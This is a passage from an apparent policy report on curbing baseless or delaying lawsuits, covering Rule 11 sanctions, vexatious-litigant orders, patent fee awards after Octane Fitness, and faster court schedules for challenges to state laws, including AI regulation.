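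Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows courts to penalize baseless filings. Anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are not frivolous, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that its purpose is not to harass, delay or run up costs. A defendant who wants sanctions must send the motion to the plaintiff and wait 21 days before filing it. If the plaintiff withdraws the claim within those 21 days, the defendant cannot file the motion. A company can therefore sue a start-up, unsettle its investors and drop the case before the 21 days end, with little risk of sanctions. Rule 11 also does not cover discovery requests, which have separate sanctions, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits.

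Judges have used Rule 11 to penalize lawyers who cited cases invented by an AI system, as in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where the penalty was $5,000. Those lawyers were careless, and Rule 11 poses much less risk to a skilled law firm that files an arguable claim to cause delay.

Rule 11 was harsher from 1983 to 1993, when judges had to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation and plaintiffs had no 21-day period in which to withdraw a challenged claim. *The Use and Impact of Rule 11* (1992), a survey of federal litigators by Marshall, Kritzer and Zemans, found that the rule had made many of them check claims more carefully and had led some to turn cases down. Critics objected that it fell heavily on civil rights plaintiffs, who often ask courts to change the law and may need the defendant's files to prove their case. There is little evidence on whether the current, milder version deters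 weak suits.

Courts can also order a vexatious litigant, someone who repeatedly files baseless cases, to get permission before filing another. A federal judge generally has to document the earlier filings, keep the order narrow and give the person a chance to respond. California's main test covers people who have lost at least five suits in seven years while representing themselves, so it does not apply to companies, which must appear through a lawyer. These orders may help courts deal with individuals who use AI to produce one complaint after another, but they do nothing about corporate campaigns like the ones against the Wegmans stores. They can also delay a valid claim by an unrepresented person with a history of baseless suits.

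### Fee awards in patent cases

A defendant that wins a patent case can recover its legal fees if the case is "exceptional". Before 2014, the defendant generally had to show either serious misconduct during the case or that the suit was both baseless and brought in bad faith, according to the law firm Finnegan. The Supreme Court rejected this test as too strict in *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness* (2014). A case is now exceptional if it stands out from others for the weakness of the loser's position or the way the loser litigated.

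Early counts differ on how much *Octane* changed fee awards. *How an "Exceptional" Case Will Cost You* cites a study in which judges awarded fees in 27 of 63 cases in the first ten months after the decision, about twice the earlier rate. Managing IP's *18% of post-Octane motions for fee awards granted* reports a much lower share. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, parties filed 60 percent more fee motions after *Octane*, and judges denied 55.5 percent of them, down from 62.9 percent.

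Patent suits declined around this time, and a white paper from IPO (2015), an association of patent owners, places the steepest drop after *Octane*. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because seven weeks later the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made many software patents easier to invalidate, and defendants were already using patent-office review to challenge patents. Filings also rose again in 2015.

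*Octane* has done little about nuisance suits because settling one can cost less than winning it. Suppose a defendant can settle for $100,000 or spend $500,000 on a case it is certain to win, with a 40 percent chance of getting its fees back. Winning would cost it $300,000 on average, so it settles, and no judge decides whether the case was exceptional. In Sterne Kessler's *Fee Awards Loom Large In Patent Law 3 Years After Octane*, Orion Armon, a patent lawyer at Cooley, credits the decision with punishing frivolous cases that reach a ruling but says it is not "curing the troll problem." Even a defendant that wins a fee award may be unable to collect if the plaintiff is a shell company with one patent and no money.

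Anti-SLAPP laws, state anti-troll laws and patent-office review can help a target before it has paid most of its legal bills. Stronger fee shifting would also put small inventors at risk, while a large manufacturer can treat a possible fee award as a business expense. The IPO paper describes concern that new legislation would discourage small inventors from suing. Judges disagree about which cases stand out enough to justify a fee award, so an inventor cannot easily predict the risk.

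### Faster rulings

Bonds, sanctions and fee awards make suing more expensive. A tenant or a small nonprofit often cannot afford the added expense, though a company with in-house lawyers can. Faster rulings instead reduce what a plaintiff gains from delay.

In the earlier example of an AI developer with a weak case against a state rule, the chance of a twelve-month pause made the suit worth $5 million on average. If courts gave a final answer in two months, the suit would only break even. A challenger with a strong case would benefit, because it would be rid of an invalid law sooner. The state would also learn sooner whether it had to write a new law, and companies outside the suit would learn sooner which rules applied.

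Federal judges can already combine a preliminary injunction hearing with the trial, but the parties often prefer to wait. After the trial judge in the Minnesota deepfake case denied an injunction in January 2025, Kohls and Franson appealed and agreed to pause the rest of the case. A year later, the Eighth Circuit noted that the case could probably have moved toward a final ruling in that time.

Congress set a faster schedule in the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the US market. It sent challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and gave the company about nine months before the ban would begin. The Supreme Court upheld the law 268 days after President Biden signed it and two days before the deadline. President Trump then postponed enforcement, a delay that a faster court schedule could not have prevented.

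A state cannot set a federal court's schedule, but Congress could set one for challenges to state laws. From 1910 to 1976, panels of three judges heard many such cases, and the loser could appeal directly to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the system for most cases because it occupied too many judges and crowded the Supreme Court's docket.

A fast schedule is hard on a plaintiff with few lawyers, particularly in a facial challenge, where *Moody* requires evidence about many products and companies. A judge can reduce that burden by deciding the as-applied claims first and leaving the facial challenge for a later trial. The as-applied claims mostly need facts about the plaintiff's own product or speech.
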